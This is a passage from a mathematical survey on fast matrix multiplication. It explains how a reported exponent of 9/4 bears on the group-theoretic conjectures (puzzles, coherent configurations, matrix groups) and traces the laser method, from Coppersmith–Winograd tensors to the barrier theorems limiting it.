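In one simple family of strong USPs, each puzzle has width 2k and 2^k words. The first half of each word is any sequence of 1s and 3s, and the second half has a 2 wherever the first half has a 1, and a 3 elsewhere. For k = 2 the words are 3333, 1323, 3132 and 1122. No column contains all three symbols, so three pieces can never overlap in one cell, and unique solvability is enough to make the puzzle strong. The capacity is therefore at least √2, which gives ω < 2.67 with m = 9.

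The best family that Cohn and colleagues found also uses only two symbols per column, and it puts the triangle of points from 2003 to good use. Each word has three parts of length k. The first contains only 1s and 2s, the second only 2s and 3s, and the third only 1s and 3s. Each part allows 2^k patterns, which one numbers from 0 to 2^k − 1. The puzzle contains the words whose three pattern numbers add up to 2^k − 1. For k = 1, one choice of numbering gives

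| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

Words now correspond to points of a triangular array with 2^k points on each side, and the three pattern numbers are the coordinates of the point. A second solution of the puzzle would give three permutations of the array, not all equal to the identity, whose product is the identity and each of which preserves one coordinate. The triple product property of the three subgroups rules this out. The group of all permutations of the array is used here only to prove that the puzzle has one solution, so it doesn't matter that its blocks are too large for it to be useful on its own.

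The triangle has 2^(k−1)(2^k + 1) points, or about 4^k/2, and the words have length 3k. The capacity is therefore at least 4^(1/3) = 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.587. With m = 6 the formula gives ω < 2.48. No puzzle with only two symbols per column can do better.

Later researchers also used computers to look for large strong USPs. *Efficiently-Verifiable Strong Uniquely Solvable Puzzles and Matrix Multiplication* (2023) reports that a search up to width 12 found large individual puzzles, but not the infinite families needed for a good bound on ω. Another obstacle was that checking whether a puzzle is strong took exponential time in the worst case.

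### How 2.41 was reached

Two words of a USP cannot share a piece, because exchanging the two identical pieces would give a second solution. The number of words is therefore at most about the number of ways to choose k/3 positions out of k, which limits the capacity to 3/2^(2/3) ≈ 1.890. Coppersmith and Winograd proved in 1990, in different terms, that ordinary USPs reach this limit. Cohn and colleagues conjectured that strong USPs reach it too. That conjecture is false, because it would imply ω = 2 when m = 3.

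They could still use ordinary USPs by choosing the three sets differently. An ordinary USP allows wrong assemblies in which all the overlaps involve three pieces, and the old sets give no contradiction there. The new sets mark the symbol 2 by putting the number 1 into the first set at that position. The equation for a triple overlap then reads −1 = 0, which is false. The price is that the elements 0 and 1 of Z_m both have special roles, so each position contributes m − 2 choices instead of m − 1. With C = 3/2^(2/3), the bound becomes

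ω ≤ (3 log m − log(27/4)) / log(m − 2).

*Fast matrix multiplication using coherent configurations* writes out this formula and notes that m = 10 is the best choice. That choice gives 2.404, which the 2005 paper states as ω < 2.41.

The tensor cw₈ of Coppersmith and Winograd gives the same number. Replacing the border rank R with m and q with m − 2 turns their bound, log_q(4R³/27), into this formula. The bound of 2.48 matches Strassen's from 1986, and a version with 24 symbols instead of three reproduces 2.376, the record in 2005. Cohn and colleagues stress that the algorithms are different, since they perform different operations on the matrix entries. The group versions also avoid border rank, and they use a Fourier transform where the older papers needed identities that seemed unmotivated. The numbers still agree because both approaches solve the same combinatorial problem of packing many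 independent products into a small space, and restating that problem in terms of groups did not by itself give a better packing.

### Coherent configurations

In 2012, Cohn and Umans replaced groups with more general structures called coherent configurations. A coherent configuration is a finite set of points whose ordered pairs are divided into classes. For any points x and y, the number of points z with (x, z) in class i and (z, y) in class j must depend only on i, j and the class of (x, y). Two further conditions concern the pairs (x, x) and the reversal of pairs. For example, the points can be strings of zeros and ones of the same length, with pairs classified by the number of positions in which their two strings differ. If two strings differ in two positions, exactly two strings differ from each of them in one position.

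The classes play the role of group elements, and these counts define how to multiply them. For a group, the counts are always 0 or 1. In general they can be larger, so an embedded matrix product gives Σ λ_{ijk}A_{ij}B_{jk}, with nonzero weights λ_{ijk}, instead of Σ A_{ij}B_{jk}. Rescaling the entries of the matrices removes these weights only in special cases.

Cohn and Umans proved that weighted products are nevertheless useful. If ω_s is the exponent of multiplication with the most convenient weights, then

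ω ≤ (3ω_s − 2)/2.

The proof takes three copies of a weighted product and keeps only some of the variables, chosen so that rescaling removes all the weights. The remaining variables form nearly n² independent ordinary products of n² × n² matrices, and Schönhage's inequality gives 2 + 2ω ≤ 3ω_s. Therefore, ω − 2 is at most 1.5 times ω_s − 2.

The advantage is that one can now use commutative configurations. Their blocks all have size 1, so one only has to fit a large matrix product into a small configuration. Applied to the constructions of 2005, the method gives upper bounds of 2.48, 2.41 and 2.376 for ω_s, but only 2.72, 2.62 and 2.564 for ω. The method was designed for proving ω = 2 and was poorly suited to anything else, because the gap between the two bounds would have disappeared only at ω_s = 2.

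### Matrix groups and infinite groups

The successful groups of 2005 consist of abelian groups and permutations. Groups of matrices over finite fields had looked at least as promising in 2003, but Blasiak, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Matrix multiplication via matrix groups*, showed that the main families of them cannot give ω = 2. If n(G) is the size of the smallest block larger than 1, then

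|S||T||U| ≤ |G|^(3/2) / n(G)^(1/2) + |G|.

Large blocks are harmful, and this inequality shows that a lack of small blocks, other than those of size 1, is harmful too, because it prevents S, T and U from being large. For the group of 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1 over a field with q elements, where q is odd, the smallest block of size greater than 1 has size (q − 1)/2, so |S||T||U| is at most about 1.4q⁴. The sum of the dᵢ³ is about q⁴, so even the largest sets the inequality allows would give a bound on the exponent that tends to 3 as q grows. The argument does not apply to direct products of such groups, because a product keeps the small blocks of its factors.

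Over the real numbers, matrix groups have better triples. One consists of three subgroups: the lower triangular matrices with 1s on the diagonal, the upper triangular matrices with 1s on the diagonal, and the orthogonal matrices, whose rows and columns have length 1 and are perpendicular. Suppose LRU = I, where L, U and R belong to these subgroups respectively. The top left entry of R equals that of LRU, which is 1. Since the first row and column of R have length 1, their other entries are zero. Then L and U have zeros there too, and repeating the argument on the remaining (n − 1) × (n − 1) matrices eventually gives L = R = U = I. Each subgroup has dimension n(n − 1)/2, nearly half of the n² dimensions of the whole group. Over a finite field the argument fails because a sum of nonzero squares can be zero.

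For two decades such examples were only an analogy, because an infinite group has an infinite-dimensional group algebra. Blasiak, Cohn and colleagues (2024) made them usable in *Finite matrix multiplication algorithms from infinite groups*. Finite subsets of an infinite group produce only finitely many products, so their method doesn't need the whole algebra. It needs only a "separating function" for each entry of the matrix product, which is 1 on the group element belonging to that entry and 0 on all others that occur. If one can build these functions from the entries of finitely many representations, which write the group elements as finite matrices, the old inequality holds with the sizes of those representations in place of the dᵢ.

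For the group of all invertible n × n matrices, the separating functions can be polynomials in the matrix entries, preferably of low degree. To prove ω = 2 this way, one would need separating polynomials of degree about q and three sets of about q^(n²/2) elements each, with an exponent that falls short of n²/2 by less than any fixed multiple of n. Blasiak and colleagues made the polynomials easier to find by using matrices of the form I + εA, up to terms in ε². Multiplying such matrices adds their A's to first order in ε, and working with border rank allows the higher-order errors. In a related group of complex matrices, they reached the required degree, but the exponent of the set sizes fell short of half the group's dimension by a fixed multiple of n.

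A partial success of this kind gives no bound on ω. In these groups, the largest representation needed is nearly as large as the total allows, and the sets must be even larger for the inequality to give a bound. Sets that large are so close to the maximum size that the natural result is ω = 2. A bound strictly between 2 and 3 would require very precise control over the lower-order terms, and Blasiak and colleagues thought it unlikely that these groups would give one.

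## What an exponent of 9/4 means for the group-theoretic conjectures

Each conjecture of the group-theoretic programme would imply ω = 2, so the value 9/4 refutes them all. Mathematicians disproved two of them in 2016 without knowing ω, using a new method from combinatorics. The others were still open in October 2026.

| Year | What would have given ω = 2 | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Sets in small abelian groups without three disjoint subsets of equal sum | False since 2016 |
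| 2003 | Non-abelian groups with large sets and small blocks | Open, some families excluded |
| 2005 | Strong uniquely solvable puzzles of capacity 3/2^(2/3) ≈ 1.890 | False since 2016 |
| 2005 | Two families of sets in an abelian group of nearly minimal order | Open, except for groups of bounded exponent |
| 2012 | Commutative coherent configurations with few classes | Open |
| 2024 | Large sets in infinite matrix groups, separated by polynomials of low degree | Open |

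Each conjecture implies ω = 2 through an inequality relating ω to the sizes of certain sets and groups. People used these inequalities to bound ω from above. Now that ω is known, the same inequalities limit how large the sets can be or how small the groups can be. Nobody seems to have published these limits yet, but each can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

### Three subsets with the same sum

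The oldest conjecture predates the programme, and *A group-theoretic approach to fast matrix multiplication* mentions it as a more combinatorial relative of its own method. In 1990, Coppersmith and Winograd considered a subset S of a finite abelian group G with no three disjoint "equivoluminous" subsets, meaning that no three disjoint subsets of S, apart from three empty ones, have the same sum. If such sets exist with log |G| arbitrarily small compared with |S|, then ω = 2.

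This would be impossible with two subsets instead of three. S has 2^|S| subsets, so if G has fewer elements than that, two of them have the same sum, and removing their common elements leaves two disjoint subsets whose sums are still equal. This argument doesn't rule out the version with three subsets, so there was some hope for it.

The connection with ω comes through the tensor cw₂. If we label each output of the group algebra of Z₃ by the negative of its group element, the nonzero cells are the triples of indices that sum to zero modulo 3. The indices in each triple are either all different or all equal, and the six cells with different indices form cw₂. Using the Fourier transform, one can multiply in the group algebra of (Z₃)^N with 3^N multiplications. The same number would be enough for the Nth power of cw₂ if one could remove every cell that has three equal indices in some position.

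A set S with N elements makes this possible. Assign one element of S to each of the N positions. For a given cell, let T₀ contain the elements at positions where all three indices are 0, and define T₁ and T₂ similarly for the indices 1 and 2. Multiply the variables by suitable complex roots of unity and average over |G|² choices of them. This removes all cells except those for which T₀, T₁ and T₂ have the same sum. By the property of S, all three sets are empty for these cells, so exactly the cells of the Nth power of cw₂ remain. This power therefore has rank at most 3^N · |G|². If log |G| is negligible compared with N, the asymptotic rank of cw₂ is 3, and Coppersmith and Winograd's formula gives ω = 2.

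Since ω = 9/4, the asymptotic rank of cw₂ is at least 3 · 2^(1/12) ≈ 3.178. Hence |G|² is at least 2^(N/12), and

log₂ |G| ≥ |S|/24.

But an older argument gives a better bound. A sunflower consists of three different sets whose pairwise intersections are all the same. Paul Erdős and Richard Rado conjectured in 1960 that every sufficiently large family of sets contains one. In 2012, Noga Alon, Amir Shpilka and Umans used sunflowers to bound |G|. Among the 2^N subsets of S, at least 2^N/|G| have the same sum. If three of these formed a sunflower, removing the common part would leave three disjoint subsets with equal sums, which S does not have, so the family contains no sunflower. If such families have at most c^N members for some constant c below 2, then |G| is at least (2/c)^N, and the conjecture of 1990 is false.

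Eric Naslund and Will Sawin proved such a bound in 2016, with c about 1.890. It gives log₂ |G| ≥ 0.08|S| for large S. This is about twice the bound from ω = 9/4, so their result counts more strongly against this conjecture than the theorem about ω does.

### Slice rank

Naslund and Sawin's proof relied on a method that Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach had found a few weeks earlier. Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt used that method to prove the cap set theorem: a subset of (Z₃)^k in which no three different elements add up to zero has at most about 2.755^k elements. Until then, nobody could rule out such sets being almost as large as the whole group, which has 3^k elements.

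Terence Tao put the argument in terms of tensors. A slice is a tensor whose entries are a function of one index times a function of the other two, and the slice rank of a tensor is the least number of slices that add up to it. The unit tensor ⟨r⟩ has slice rank r, so if setting variables to zero in a tensor leaves r independent multiplications, the tensor has slice rank at least r. For (Z₃)^k, take the tensor whose entry is 1 if x + y + z = 0 and 0 otherwise. Over the field with three elements, it is the product of the k factors 1 − (xᵢ + yᵢ + zᵢ)². Each term in the expansion has degree at most 2k, and so has degree at most 2k/3 in at least one of x, y and z. Grouping the terms by this low-degree part gives one slice for each part. There are about 2.755^k monomials of degree at most 2k/3 in which no exponent exceeds 2, so the slice rank is at most about 3 · 2.755^k. On a cap set, the only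 nonzero entries are those with x = y = z, so the slice rank is at least the size of the set, which gives the theorem.

This argument would fail over the complex numbers, because there the Fourier transform turns the same tensor into 3^k independent multiplications. But setting variables to zero depends only on which cells are nonzero, so we can use whichever field gives the best bound. The group-theoretic method selects its matrix products by setting variables to zero, ignoring all but certain group elements.

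In 2016 Jonah Blasiak, Cohn, Umans and four colleagues used this to rule out a large class of groups. Suppose an abelian group H contains several matrix products, each with a volume V equal to the product of its three dimensions. A proof that ω = 2 would need the values of V^(2/3) to add up to nearly |H|. In high tensor powers, a square matrix product of volume V contains nearly V^(2/3) independent multiplications, so the group tensor would contain nearly |H| of them. But slice rank limits the number to about |H|^0.923 for powers of Z₃. A similar bound holds for all abelian groups of bounded exponent, where adding any element to itself some fixed number of times gives zero.

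### How large strong puzzles can be

An exponent of 9/4 disproves several conjectures, including the strong USP conjecture. It states that the capacity C of strong uniquely solvable puzzles (USPs), the growth rate of the number of words per letter, is 3/2^(2/3) ≈ 1.890, the largest value that counting allows. In 2005 nobody knew another upper bound, and *Group-theoretic algorithms for matrix multiplication* gave no reason to doubt the conjecture.

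Each word of length k gives a matrix product of volume 2^k in (Z₃)^k, and each such product contains about 2^(2k/3) independent multiplications. C^k words therefore give about (C · 2^(2/3))^k independent multiplications in total. The slice rank bound limits this total to 2.755^k, so C is at most about 1.736.

The theorem about ω gives another upper bound. By the 2005 inequality, ω ≤ 3(log m − log C)/log(m − 1) for every integer m ≥ 3. Inserting ω = 9/4 and solving for C gives

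C ≤ m/(m − 1)^(3/4).

| m | Upper bound on C |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.784 |
| 4 | 1.755 |
| 5 | 1.768 |
| 6 | 1.794 |

The best choice is m = 4. The resulting bound would have been enough to refute the conjecture, but slice rank gives a better one, 1.736. The largest capacity anyone has constructed is 2^(2/3) ≈ 1.587, so the true value lies between 1.587 and 1.736.

This also shows that strong puzzles cannot reach the true exponent. To give ω ≤ 9/4, they would need the full capacity of 1.755. With a capacity of 1.736, the formula gives ω ≤ 2.28 at best, again at m = 4, which would have been a record until this autumn.

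### The two-families conjecture

The second conjecture of 2005 was harder to attack, because it allows any abelian group. It concerns n pairs of sets, A₁, B₁ to Aₙ, Bₙ, in an abelian group H. They have to satisfy two conditions:

- For each i, the differences b − a with a in Aᵢ and b in Bᵢ are all different.
- A difference between members of the same pair never equals a difference b − a with a in Aᵢ and b in Bⱼ for i ≠ j.

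The two-families conjecture states that, for arbitrarily large n, this is possible with |Aᵢ||Bᵢ| ≥ n^(2−o(1)) in a group of order n^(2+o(1)).

Such pairs give matrix products by a construction in H³. Choose three pairs, with numbers u, v and w, and form the sets

Aᵤ × {0} × B_w, Bᵤ × Aᵥ × {0} and {0} × Bᵥ × A_w.

Each of the six original sets appears once, so if |Aᵢ||Bᵢ| is n^α, the volume of the matrix product is n^(3α). The products interfere with one another if one uses all choices of u, v and w. But if one fixes the sum u + v + w and then chooses carefully, about n² products remain independent. If H has order n^β, Schönhage's inequality now gives n² · n^(αω) ≤ n^(3β), or

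ω ≤ (3β − 2)/α.

For α = β = 2, the right side is 2. But with ω = 9/4 and α = 2, β must be at least 13/6. So if every product |Aᵢ||Bᵢ| is at least n², the group has at least n^(13/6) elements. For a million pairs, that is at least 10¹³ elements, while the conjectured size was about 10¹².

In the best construction known in 2005, H consists of strings of 2ℓ numbers modulo m. Each choice of ℓ positions gives a pair of sets. One contains the strings that are nonzero exactly at those positions, and the other contains the strings that are nonzero exactly at the remaining positions. Differences within a pair are nonzero everywhere, while differences between sets from different pairs have a zero somewhere. For m = 5, there are about 4^ℓ pairs, each with |A||B| = 16^ℓ = n², and the group has 25^ℓ elements. According to the conjecture, about 16^ℓ elements would be enough. The theorem shows that at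 least 20.1^ℓ are needed, which leaves less than half the room for improvement that people had hoped for.

Slice rank had refuted the conjecture for groups of bounded exponent, including powers of Z₅ as in this example, but it gives no similar refutation for large cyclic groups. Felix Behrend showed in 1946 that the numbers from 0 to n − 1 include a set of size n/2^(O(√log n)) without three equally spaced members. As Li explains, setting variables to zero in polynomial multiplication can leave as many independent multiplications as such a set has members. For cyclic groups, this number is n^(1−o(1)), nearly the order of the group, so counting independent multiplications cannot rule out ω = 2. The theorem about ω applies to every abelian group, including large cyclic groups.

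### Large sets force large blocks

Suppose that three sets S, T and U in a non-abelian group G have the triple product property, and that the largest block of the group algebra has size d. Then

(|S||T||U|)^(ω/3) ≤ d^(ω−2) · |G|.

For ω = 9/4 this becomes

d ≥ (|S||T||U|)³ / |G|⁴.

If each set has |G|^0.48 elements, for example, some block has size at least |G|^0.32. A proof of ω = 2 required sets of size |G|^(1/2−o(1)), and for these some block must also have size |G|^(1/2−o(1)). This is essentially the maximum, since the squares of the block sizes add up to |G|. The reduction would then replace a large matrix product with several others, at least one about as large.

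The last conclusion holds for any ω above 2, not only 9/4. For sets of size |G|^(1/2−o(1)), the general inequality gives d^(ω−2) ≥ |G|^((ω−2)/2−o(1)). Taking the root of order ω − 2 then gives d ≥ |G|^(1/2−o(1)). If ω were 2, the inequality would give no useful lower bound on d, and the blocks could be small.

In Cohn and Umans's race between sets of average size |G|^(1/α) and a largest block of size |G|^(1/γ), the theorem now implies

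α − 2 ≥ (γ − 2)/(4γ + 1).

When α and γ are both close to 2, γ − 2 can therefore be at most about nine times α − 2. A proof of ω = 2 needed this ratio to grow without limit. When γ is 4, α is at least 2.118, so the hypothetical group with γ = 4 and α = 2.1, which would have given ω ≤ 2.21, cannot exist.

The examples from 2003 all fit this pattern:

- **Permutations of a triangle.** For a triangular array with n points on each side, α − 2 is at most about 1.3/log n, but γ − 2 is only on the order of 1/(n log n). The blocks win the race by a factor of about n.
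- **Permutations with labels.** Take n copies of the cyclic group of order 2n, together with all permutations of the copies. This group has three suitable subgroups with n! elements each, and its largest block also has size exactly n!, so these sets only give a tie. *A group-theoretic approach to fast matrix multiplication* mentions a more complicated variant in which α is slightly ahead.
- **Heisenberg groups.** Over the real numbers, these have dimension 2n + 1 and contain three suitable subgroups of dimension n, so the corresponding α tends to 2. Over a finite field with q elements, the construction needs a quadratic form that is zero only at the zero vector, and such forms exist only for n ≤ 2. Even if it had worked for all n, it would have ended in a tie, because the largest blocks have size qⁿ, the same as the subgroups.

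Earlier work had ruled out some families before November. In 2017 Blasiak, Cohn, Umans and two colleagues proved that symmetric groups give no bound below 3 if each of the three sets consists of all permutations that preserve each part of some partition of the points. This includes the triangle construction. For 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1 over large finite fields, the 2022 work on matrix groups implies that α cannot drop below 2.25 in the limit. The theorem about ω gives a lower bound of only 2.077, because it uses only the size of the group's largest block.

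The most recent hope was infinite groups, such as that of all invertible n × n matrices. With separating polynomials of degree about q and sets of q^s elements, a proof of ω = 2 needed s to fall short of n²/2 by less than any fixed multiple of n. Polynomials of degree up to q in n² variables form a space of dimension about q^(n²), and the largest representation they involve has size about q^(n(n−1)/2). Putting these numbers into the inequality with ω = 9/4 gives

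s ≤ n²/2 − n/18.

The shortfall is therefore at least n/18. The triangular and orthogonal matrices that inspired this line of work have dimension n²/2 − n/2, so their shortfall is n/2.

### Coherent configurations

Cohn and Umans conjectured in 2012 that commutative coherent configurations are enough to prove ω = 2. This would require commutative configurations with only n^(2+o(1)) classes that contain an n × n matrix product, possibly a weighted one. Let ω_s be the exponent of weighted products. With ω = 9/4, their inequality ω ≤ (3ω_s − 2)/2 gives ω_s ≥ 13/6, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

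In November 2026, shortly before the lower bound appeared, Li proved that the two exponents are equal. For a single value of the summation index j, rescaling the outputs removes the weights, but different values of j require different rescalings of the same outputs. The untwisting lemma from OpenAI's upper bound allows such differences in how tensors use a shared leg, so it can combine the rescaled pieces into an ordinary matrix product in high tensor powers.

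A commutative configuration that contains an n × n product must therefore have at least n^(9/4) classes. Li's result also removes the penalty that made these configurations look weak, so the upper bounds on ω_s from the 2005 constructions, the best of which is 2.376, now hold for ω as well. This would have advanced the programme in 2012, but Li's result came a month after the algorithm with exponent 9/4.

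### Can groups reach 9/4?

An exponent of 9/4 refutes the conjectures but not the method, whose inequalities are still correct. A suitable group could still give ω ≤ 9/4. In 2003, Cohn and Umans wrote that it would be strange if the best bound from groups were "some constant strictly between 2 and 3". We now know that it is, but not whether the constant is 9/4 or larger.

The goals are now easier in one respect, because the sets can be smaller. In a non-abelian group whose blocks are negligibly small, three sets of size about |G|^(4/9) would be enough, instead of |G|^(1/2). In the two-families construction, a group of order n^(13/6+o(1)) would be enough. Slice rank does not rule out groups of bounded exponent for this purpose. For powers of Z₃, it excludes only bounds below about 2.168.

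An obvious place to look for such groups is the polynomial algorithm. It is already a group algebra algorithm in a trivial sense. Multiplication in the complex group algebra of an abelian group of order r amounts to r separate multiplications of numbers, so any matrix multiplication algorithm with r multiplications embeds a matrix product in this algebra. The group-theoretic method also requires the matrix entries to correspond to group elements and the group's multiplication table to keep the terms distinct.

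Several parts of OpenAI's proof do have this character. Polynomial multiplication can take place in the group algebra of a large enough cyclic group, with interpolation as the Fourier transform. The original form of the separation step also uses a Fourier transform, as *What the Machine Invented* describes. For M tensors that share a leg, it combines 5M copies of their partial direct sum using roots of unity, which leaves only the terms whose labels satisfy a certain linear equation. The limit then removes the terms that mix different tensors.

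Other parts of the proof are harder to translate. The concavity step replaces two polynomials g and h by the combination g + th, so it does more than select some of the original variables. The proof also introduces auxiliary tensors and cancels them at the end. According to Li, this cancellation completely scrambles the coefficients, and the argument lies outside the frameworks that describe the group-theoretic approach, which fix a basis and then set variables to zero. Pass gives an explicit identity that avoids the cancellation, but the identity still uses interpolation and a formal parameter in ways that don't correspond to the triple product property.

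The new algorithm's reliance on limits does not rule out a group version, since the algorithms of Strassen and of Coppersmith and Winograd also rely on limits and have group versions. But *Group-theoretic algorithms for matrix multiplication* notes that the translation does not seem to be systematic, so there is no general method to apply to the new algorithm. A group version would probably need cyclic groups of growing order, because the polynomials must keep getting longer for the exponent to approach 9/4.

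Nobody seems to have published a group-theoretic follow-up to OpenAI's upper bound so far. Doğan and colleagues list the papers that had followed the bound by 9 November and describe none of them as group-theoretic. As of early December, Cohn and Umans do not seem to have commented publicly on the lower bound or on what they would now want from the group-theoretic programme.

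## The laser method and the theorems that limit it

The laser method, which produced every record from 1986 to August 2026, works by finding matrix products in high powers of a tensor that takes little computation. From 2014 on, computer scientists proved theorems limiting how far the method could lower the upper bound on the exponent.

### A cheap tensor

Coppersmith and Winograd's smaller tensor, cw_q, encodes q + 1 numbers:

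- x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀ for each i from 1 to q,
- the inner product x₁y₁ + … + x_q y_q.

Strassen's tensor from the 1980s consists of the first q numbers alone. Computing all q + 1 numbers term by term takes 3q multiplications, but q + 2 are enough in the limit as λ goes to zero. Write X for the sum of x₁, …, x_q and Y for the sum of y₁, …, y_q. The products are

- x₀y₀,
- Pᵢ = (x₀ + λxᵢ)(y₀ + λyᵢ) for each i,
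- S = (x₀ + λ²X)(y₀ + λ²Y).

As with Strassen's tensor, (Pᵢ − x₀y₀)/λ tends to x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀. For the inner product, add up the Pᵢ:

(P₁ + … + P_q − q·x₀y₀)/λ² = (x₀Y + Xy₀)/λ + x₁y₁ + … + x_q y_q.

The first term on the right grows without limit as λ shrinks. But (S − x₀y₀)/λ³ equals that term plus λXY, so subtracting this quotient leaves the inner product with an error of −λXY, which vanishes as λ goes to zero. The inner product therefore takes only one more multiplication than the q + 1 that Strassen's tensor requires.

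### From a high power to independent products

The variable x₀ goes in block 0 and x₁, …, x_q go in block 1, and the y's are split the same way. On the third leg, the inner product forms block 0 and the other outputs form block 1. Every term uses block 0 on one leg and block 1 on the other two. This divides cw_q into three parts, each a thin matrix product of volume q: x₀ times the y's, y₀ times the x's, and the inner product.

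In the 3N-th tensor power, each block has a label of 3N zeros and ones. Each part has three labels, one per leg, and in every position exactly one of the three has a 0. The method then sets to zero all variables in blocks whose label does not have exactly N zeros. About 27^N parts remain. In each of them, each of the three thin products occurs N times, so the part is a product of two q^N × q^N matrices.

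Schönhage's inequality requires products with no variables in common, and these share many, so one has to set more blocks to zero. For N = 1 this can be done by hand. The labels with one zero are 011, 101 and 110, and the six parts are the six ways of assigning them to the three legs. If we keep only 011 and 101 on the first leg, 101 and 110 on the second, and 110 and 011 on the third, then only the parts (011, 101, 110) and (101, 110, 011) survive, and they have no block in common. So (q + 2)³ multiplications give two separate products of q × q matrices, and 2q^ω ≤ (q + 2)³. For q = 30 this already gives ω < 2.854.

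For large N, each surviving product needs its own label on the first leg, and only about (27/4)^N labels have N zeros. Coppersmith and Winograd came close to this limit by choosing the blocks at random in a clever way. A given label occurs in about 4^N products. Take a prime M a few times larger than that, and random numbers w₀, w₁, …, w_{3N} modulo M. Then assign a number modulo M to each label, where the sums run over all positions t:

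- a = Σ wₜIₜ for a label I on the first leg,
- b = w₀ + Σ wₜJₜ for a label J on the second leg,
- c = (w₀ + Σ wₜ(2 − Kₜ))/2 for a label K on the third leg.

In every part, Iₜ + Jₜ + Kₜ = 2 at each position, so a + b = 2c, which means a, c and b are equally spaced. Choose a set of numbers modulo M with no three different equally spaced members, and set to zero every block whose number is not in the set. A product survives only if a, b and c are all in the set, and then they must be equal.

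Behrend's sets have M^(1−o(1)) members, so roughly one product in M survives. Since M is about 4^N, this leaves about 27^N/4^N = (27/4)^N products, up to factors that do not affect the exponent. Some of these may still share a label, but two products with a common label both survive with probability only about 1/M². For a large enough M, there are therefore fewer surviving pairs with a common label than surviving products. Setting one more block to zero for each pair removes the conflicts and still leaves about (27/4)^N products.

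Schönhage's inequality then gives Coppersmith and Winograd's bound log_q(4R³/27) with R = q + 2:

ω ≤ log_q(4(q + 2)³/27).

The right side is 3.24 for q = 2, which is useless because the exponent is already known to be at most 3. It reaches its minimum of about 2.404 at q = 8 and then rises slowly towards 3.

### Three terms for free

The same q + 2 multiplications can compute a slightly larger tensor. Replacing the product x₀y₀ by (x₀ + λ³x_{q+1})(y₀ + λ³y_{q+1}), where x_{q+1} and y_{q+1} are new variables, adds x₀y_{q+1} + x_{q+1}y₀ to the inner product in the limit and changes nothing else. One can also make x₀y₀ a separate output, since that product is already available. The result is the big Coppersmith–Winograd tensor CW_q. Its sides have length q + 2, the same as its border rank, so its asymptotic rank is exactly q + 2.

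The new variables and the new output form block 2 on their legs. Each of the three new terms is a single multiplication, with labels 0, 0 and 2 in some order. The labels of every part still add up to 2, which is all that the random choice of blocks relies on, so the method works as before. One only has to choose the share α of positions that use the three old parts. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall (2014), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, give a formula for the result, which amounts to

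H((2−α)/3, 2α/3, (1−α)/3) + (ωα/3) · log₂ q ≤ log₂(q + 2)

for every α. Here H is the entropy, in bits, of how often the labels 0, 1 and 2 occur on one leg. It measures the number of independent products, and the second term accounts for their volume. For q = 6, the best choice is α ≈ 0.95 and the bound is ω < 2.3872. So using the new terms in one position out of twenty lowers the bound from 2.404 to 2.387.

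### Higher powers and combination loss

Coppersmith and Winograd then applied the method to the square of CW_q and obtained 2.3755. This improvement is surprising, since every power of the square is also a power of CW_q. Ambainis and colleagues trace the gain to merging. Grouping the square's blocks by the sum of their two labels combines 36 parts into 15. For example, two thin products of volume q have the label sums 0, 1 and 3. They share a block, so the first analysis could keep at most one of them, but together they form a single matrix product of volume 2q. The three parts whose sums are 1, 1 and 2 in some order are not matrix products, and each needs its own application of the laser method.

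Andrew Stothers lowered the bound to 2.3730 using the fourth power, Virginia Vassilevska Williams to 2.3728642 using the eighth, and François Le Gall to 2.3728639 using the thirty-second. At high powers, different mixtures of parts can have the same labels on every leg, so the random choice of blocks leaves unwanted products along with the wanted ones. If there are m unwanted products for each wanted one, the older clean-up kept about one wanted product in m. *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2024) keeps one in √m by selecting wanted products at random and zeroing every variable that none of them uses. This lowered the bound to 2.3728596.

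Ran Duan, Hongxun Wu and Renfei Zhou made the next improvement after noticing an inefficiency they called combination loss. In the square, the label sum 2 can arise as 0 + 2, 1 + 1 or 2 + 0, and different parts use these in different proportions. A matrix product built from several kinds of parts therefore uses only a tiny fraction of the variables in some of its blocks, but the method reserves the whole blocks for it. Duan, Wu and Zhou let many products share blocks on one leg, where they mostly need different variables. This asymmetric version of the method brought the bound to 2.371552 by early 2024, and *Faster Rectangular Matrix Multiplication by Combination Loss Analysis* (2023) extended the idea to matrices that are not square. Allowing more asymmetry and solving larger optimisation problems lowered the bound to 2.371177 by August 2026.

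### The limit of 2.3725 and how later records got below it

A barrier theorem bounds what a given method can achieve, whatever the true value of ω. To prove one for the laser method, Ambainis and colleagues replaced the recursion through higher powers with a single step. This step starts from any power of CW_q, sets any blocks to zero, and merges surviving products whenever their sum is again a matrix product. The resulting products must share no variables. This "laser method with merging" includes every analysis known in 2014, and also allows other groupings of blocks and powers that are not powers of two.

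The proof counts labels. Products that remain separate need separate labels on each leg, as before, so the new question is how large a merged product can become. In powers of CW_q, products can merge only if, in every position, one of the three legs has the label 0 in all of them. This restriction limits the gain from merging to an additional term on the left side of the condition above:

((ω − 2)/3) · H((1−α)/2, α, (1−α)/2).

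For q = 5, the value used for the records of the time, the method therefore cannot give a bound below 2.3078. Ambainis and colleagues suspect that the true limit is higher. The limit varies with q and is only 2.2387 for q = 1, but the standard analysis gives no bound better than 2.63 in that case.

The second limit, 2.3725, is for the standard analysis alone. One can apply the method with merging to a higher power of CW₅, taking as given the standard estimates for the parts that are not matrix products. This leaves less freedom, so the limit rises with the power:

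| Power of CW₅ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from the standard analysis | 2.3935 | 2.3756 | 2.3730 | 2.3729 | 2.3729 |
| Limit with merging | 2.3078 | 2.3349 | 2.3659 | 2.3723 | 2.3725 |

The limit for the 16th power also applies to the 32nd, the 64th and all further powers in the sequence. So the standard analysis was already within 0.0004 of the best bound it could give, and larger computers would not have improved the result much.

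Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that even their refined method, applied to the 32nd power of CW₅, cannot get below 2.3725. Asymmetric hashing can get below this number because it improves the estimates that the theorem takes as given. For parts that are not matrix products, the standard analysis allowed only one product per block, but these parts yield more when products share blocks. The later records therefore do not contradict the theorem, and none came near 2.3078.

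### Barriers for every way of extracting products

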